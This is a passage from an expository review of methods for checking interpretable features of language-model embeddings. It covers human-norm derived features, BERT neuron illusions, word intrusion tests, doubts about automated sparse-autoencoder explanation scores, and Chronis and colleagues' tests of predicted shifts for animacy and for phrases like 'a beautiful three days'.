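| Cooking | Pleasant, Needs, Happy | hot, food, wood | found in kitchens, used for cooking, requires gas |
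| Noun compounds | Biomotion, Face, Speech | person, place, work | has doors, used for transportation, a bird |

Chronis and colleagues consider the Binder and Buchanan features reasonable. The McRae features make sense for artillery and cooking, probably because the McRae norms include similar things, such as guns and ovens, but they have no obvious interpretation for the other three uses. The McRae features for *haunt* in the sentence about demons, which include "is expensive" and "is smelly", have no obvious interpretation either.

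The McRae features had done well on the SemCor and homonym tests, but neither test could easily reveal this failure because the SemCor score doesn't use the feature names and the homonyms all have concrete meanings. Inspecting the feature profiles revealed a serious fault that a researcher choosing norms by score would have missed.

The contrastive method has its own weakness, because its lists rank differences without giving their size. Most McRae features are zero for most nouns, so "a bird" could top a list with a tiny difference. The nonsense may be partly due to the McRae norms having no suitable features for these uses. If so, it would be better to show the reader no features.

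### Patterns that readers find too easily

A reader can easily explain a result after seeing it. For artillery fire, the Binder features UpperLimb, Communication and Social seem to fit, since soldiers handle weapons, shout orders and fight in groups. But Harm and Fearful would have fitted at least as well, and neither is among the top five.

Such judgements can be very lenient. Suppose a reader would accept any 20 of the 65 Binder features as sensible for artillery fire. Five features drawn at random would include at least one acceptable feature 85% of the time and at least two 49% of the time. A list with two convincing features is therefore weak evidence unless someone decided beforehand which features would count.

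Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a related problem in single dimensions of BERT, which they call neurons. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and used BERT's final vector for a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They then read the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and gave their dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who read only the Quora questions might have concluded that the neuron represents questions about song meanings.

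To test how common such patterns were, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed sets of ten sentences to pairs of annotators. The annotators knew the source of the sentences but not how they had been selected.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
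| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns they found for neurons. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special meaning. The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

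Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each source covers a narrow region of BERT's space. Nearby sentences in that space tend to be alike, so the top ten sentences for a neuron often have something in common whatever the neuron represents. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns, and one reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Some directions had a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues tracked how often common words appeared as a neuron's value rose. Within any one source, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word combinations showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four sources.

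Derived features are less prone to this illusion because their names come from human ratings rather than from reading top examples. But Turton and colleagues trained their networks on news sentences. Inspecting several kinds of text might show whether the Harm feature still tracks harm in a novel or a recipe, which inspecting more news sentences would not.

### Word intrusion and blind judges

Inspection is more reliable when the judges don't know the expected answer, as in the word intrusion test. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) designed this test in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which give each word in a collection of documents a probability within each topic. They took the five most probable words of a random topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. The share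 of people who pick the intruder is called model precision.

Most people asked to pick the word that doesn't belong among *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *apple*, *pig* and *cow* would pick *apple*. In this kind of test, a topic's precision is the share of people who pick the word from outside the topic. Guessing among six words would give an average precision of 1/6. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight people tested picked *taxis*, which belonged to the topic, so the topic's precision was at most 1/8.

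Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model, and people found the topics least coherent in the one that generally predicted unseen documents best. Researchers had been using prediction as a proxy for quality, but in this test it was a poor one. Precision was somewhat lower when the displayed words had many WordNet senses (a rank correlation of −.235), which is a reason to show words in sentences when testing features in context.

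Researchers soon applied the test to embeddings, treating each dimension like a topic. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) used four top words and one intruder. *SPINE* (2017) had online workers judge 300 of the 1,000 dimensions in each of several embeddings, chosen at random, which avoids relying on selected examples. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls the test the "de facto" way to evaluate interpretability.

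*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that the word intrusion test is expensive and gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each dimension. Language models can reduce the cost. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), GPT-3.5 gave results consistent with those of three human annotators. The experiment asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time.

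Judges in the standard test also don't see the name of the dimension. *Word Equations* (2020) added it as a hint for some questions, and the hints significantly improved performance (p = .040), though a p-value just below .05 is modest evidence. A stricter test would compare hints that give the correct name with hints that give another dimension's name. If the correct name, such as "Harm", helped judges find the intruder no more than a wrong name, such as "Vision", it would be uninformative.

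*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the test to features that respond to words in context. Judges saw four short passages that activated a sparse autoencoder feature and one that did not, with the relevant words highlighted. The human judges, who were Paulo and Belrose themselves, found the intruder 65% of the time over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

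They also tested whether the size of a feature's value has a visible meaning. All five passages now activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its range. When four passages had the highest values and one had the lowest, a language model found the odd one out 51% of the time. When the four had low values, it almost never did better than chance. This matters for derived features because readers rely on the difference between a Harm of 2 and a Harm of 5 as well as on the feature's name.

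The same design would work for derived features. Judges could see five sentences about weapons, tools and limbs, four with high Harm values and one with a low value. They could also receive a hint, either the feature's correct name or a wrong one.

### How far to trust automated explanations

Researchers can't inspect every feature of a large sparse autoencoder, so they rely on descriptions and scores from language models. Recent studies have found several reasons to be cautious about these scores.

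Some scoring methods cannot detect a bad description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two checks, one that removes correct labels from a concept and one that adds extra labels. A useful score should get worse in both cases, but many common scores fail these checks. For example, a score based only on passages that strongly activate a sailing feature doesn't penalise an overly broad description such as "any English text", which covers all of those passages.

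Even a sound scoring method can give trivial features high scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar scores for trained and random models using fuzzing, in which a language model reads a feature's description and judges whether the highlighted words in a passage match it. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models than in the largest one, Pythia-6.9B. A control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred scored near chance. Features of the randomised versions tended to respond to one or a few specific words, so they may have been easy to describe correctly. In the trained model's later layers, features responded to more varied words, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

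Different features can also share a description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits of information. Knowing the label still leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty on average, as much as in a choice between seven equally likely features. Some of the shared labels may be correct, since several layers could each have a feature for plural nouns, but a reader can't tell from the label how those features differ.

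Descriptions may also fail on new wording. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), paraphrasing the text switched off some features that looked interpretable in their top examples. This happened mainly to rare features in TopK autoencoders, where a small change can push a feature below the cutoff. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that most evaluations test a label only on the kind of text that produced it, in a single language. It cites a finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates largely different features.

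Automated scores still seem useful for finding features that deserve a closer look, though a high score doesn't establish that a description is right. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that reappeared when researchers retrained an autoencoder with features that did not. Perfect explanation scores were about 4.5 times more common among those that reappeared. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of .85 between their own intruder scores and those of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

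Binder features avoid some of these problems because each has a name and supporting human ratings. Rewording a sentence is still a useful test. The derived features of *lemon* should hardly change between "She peeled the lemon" and "She took the peel off the lemon".

### Predicting a named shift

An explanation is more convincing if the evidence could have contradicted it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires such evidence when checking systems where one network describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from that description. The words could become a private code that allows perfect reconstruction but means nothing to people. Swapping the names of an embedding's features creates the same problem.

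For derived features, researchers can meet this condition by stating in advance which named features should rise or fall between two sentences. If they make ten independent predictions, and rises and falls are equally likely, guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). If the names were swapped, each prediction would refer to a different column, so many would probably fail. This makes prediction a stricter test than reading features and explaining them afterwards.

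Chronis and colleagues tested a prediction from linguistics about phrases such as "a beautiful three days", where a singular "a" comes before a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number. Linguists have argued that this order presents the noun as a single unit, like a measurement. For example, someone can play "five boring songs" with a good one in between, but "a boring five songs" sounds wrong unless the five were played in a row. If the derived features reflect this, "measure" and "unit" should be higher for *days* in "a beautiful three days" than in "three beautiful days".

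Chronis and colleagues compared a sample of 1,000 sentences built from templates with versions in the ordinary word order. They derived the noun's Buchanan features in both versions and ranked them by how much they changed. The five features most associated with the unusual order were "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow". The prediction succeeded, and "one" also fits the idea of a single unit, but "green" and "grow" have no clear explanation.

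The success is unlikely to be luck. Even if ten of the 3,981 Buchanan features would have counted as measurement words, the chance of finding at least two of them among five random features is about 1 in 16,000. "Measure" and "unit" probably tend to rise together, so it is more cautious to count them as a single success. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is still only about 1.2%.

The size of the effect is less clear because Chronis and colleagues do not report the average change. In a pair they chose for its particularly sharp difference, the "measure" feature for *meals* was .18 in "They consumed an ugly five meals", compared with .05 in the ordinary word order, and "unit" was .13, compared with .04.

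They also found that the values for "animal", "child" and "human" were higher in the ordinary order. They connect this with an observation that the unusual order sounds worse with nouns for people or animals that act. They say nobody had explicitly proposed this association, so their explanation came after the fact and deserves less weight than the result for "measure".

Word order offers a simpler explanation of the main result. In "a beautiful three days", the number is next to *days*, while in "three beautiful days" the adjective separates them. BERT's vector for *days* may contain more information about a neighbouring number, which could raise "measure" even if the construction had no effect. A useful control would be "the beautiful three days", which keeps the number next to the noun but replaces the singular "a" with "the". If "measure" rose as much there, the position of the number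 would be enough to explain the increase.

### Moving nouns between subject and object

Chronis and colleagues' other prediction was that the derived features Biomotion, Body and Human would rise when a noun becomes the grammatical subject, because subjects tend to be people or animals that act. They cite an experiment by Kako (2006), in which people rated the invented noun *rom* as more animate because it was the subject of "The rom mecked the zarg".

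The researchers used 486 English sentences, each in a natural version, such as "a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner", and a version with the two nouns swapped, such as "a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". They derived the Binder features of both nouns in each version.

Natural subjects had higher values for Biomotion, Body and Human than natural objects. This difference shows little about context, since words such as *cat* and *dog* often occur as subjects and would have high values anywhere. The swapped sentences test the effect of context more directly because they compare a word with itself. The values of the animate features fell when subjects moved to the object position, and Biomotion rose when objects became subjects. Several of these changes remained significant after Chronis and colleagues corrected for testing many features.

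They then tested how well the Binder features predict whether a noun is the subject or the object. Using 300 of the sentences, they built a logistic regression by adding features one at a time and keeping the most predictive. Its accuracy on held-out sentences was 80% for natural sentences and 73% for swapped ones.

The second figure is more impressive than it looks. If the features ignored context, *chambermaid* would have the same features in both versions, and the regression would predict the same role both times. One of those predictions would be wrong, because the noun changes roles. The two accuracies would therefore add up to 100%, so 80% on natural sentences would mean only 20% on swapped ones.

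In another test, Chronis and colleagues tried to predict whether a noun came from a natural or a swapped sentence. They did this separately for subjects and objects, so the noun's role could not help. Accuracy was 70% for subjects and 71% for objects, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the features reflect the sentence but also retain information about the word in general. Some of the accuracy could instead come from how BERT responds to strange sentences.

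The embeddings may be right to retain word-level information, since people would probably also rate a chambermaid as more animate than a head, whichever one was the agent of "stick". Correct features should change with the role while preserving this difference, but nobody has rated these sentences, so we don't know how much the role should matter relative to the word.

Shuffling the feature names would not change these accuracies or a similarity score. The evidence for the names is that Biomotion, Body and Human changed in the direction expected from Kako's result.

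### Effects of the model and effects of the probe

Even when a prediction succeeds, the effect could come from the probe rather than from BERT. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had to treat "human", "child" and "animal" as signs of animacy, which is an interpretation.

In the subject experiment, the probe alone could produce the expected result. Animate words such as *dog* occur as subjects more often than words such as *bone*, so their average vectors in the training data may contain more information about subject position. The probe could then learn to associate subject position with Biomotion. Moving any noun into that position would raise its Biomotion value, even if BERT represented the change as purely grammatical. Similarly, nouns for measurements often follow numbers, so a probe could learn to associate a nearby number with "measure".

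Training the probe only on words in object position would help separate the two explanations, because the probe could no longer learn that animate words are more often subjects. If Biomotion still rose when a noun became the subject, the effect would more likely come from BERT's own representation.

Chronis and colleagues also suggest training a separate classifier for animacy and seeing which derived features it relies on most. They note that this too depends on subjective labels, since people may disagree about whether a clock that sings the hour is animate.

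How much the distinction matters depends on the claim. Chronis and colleagues treat BERT as a compressed record of how people use language, and for that purpose a statistical link between subjects and animate features is already informative. A reader who wants to know whether *head* seems more animate in one particular sentence also needs to know whether people see the same change. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the nouns in the swapped sentences.
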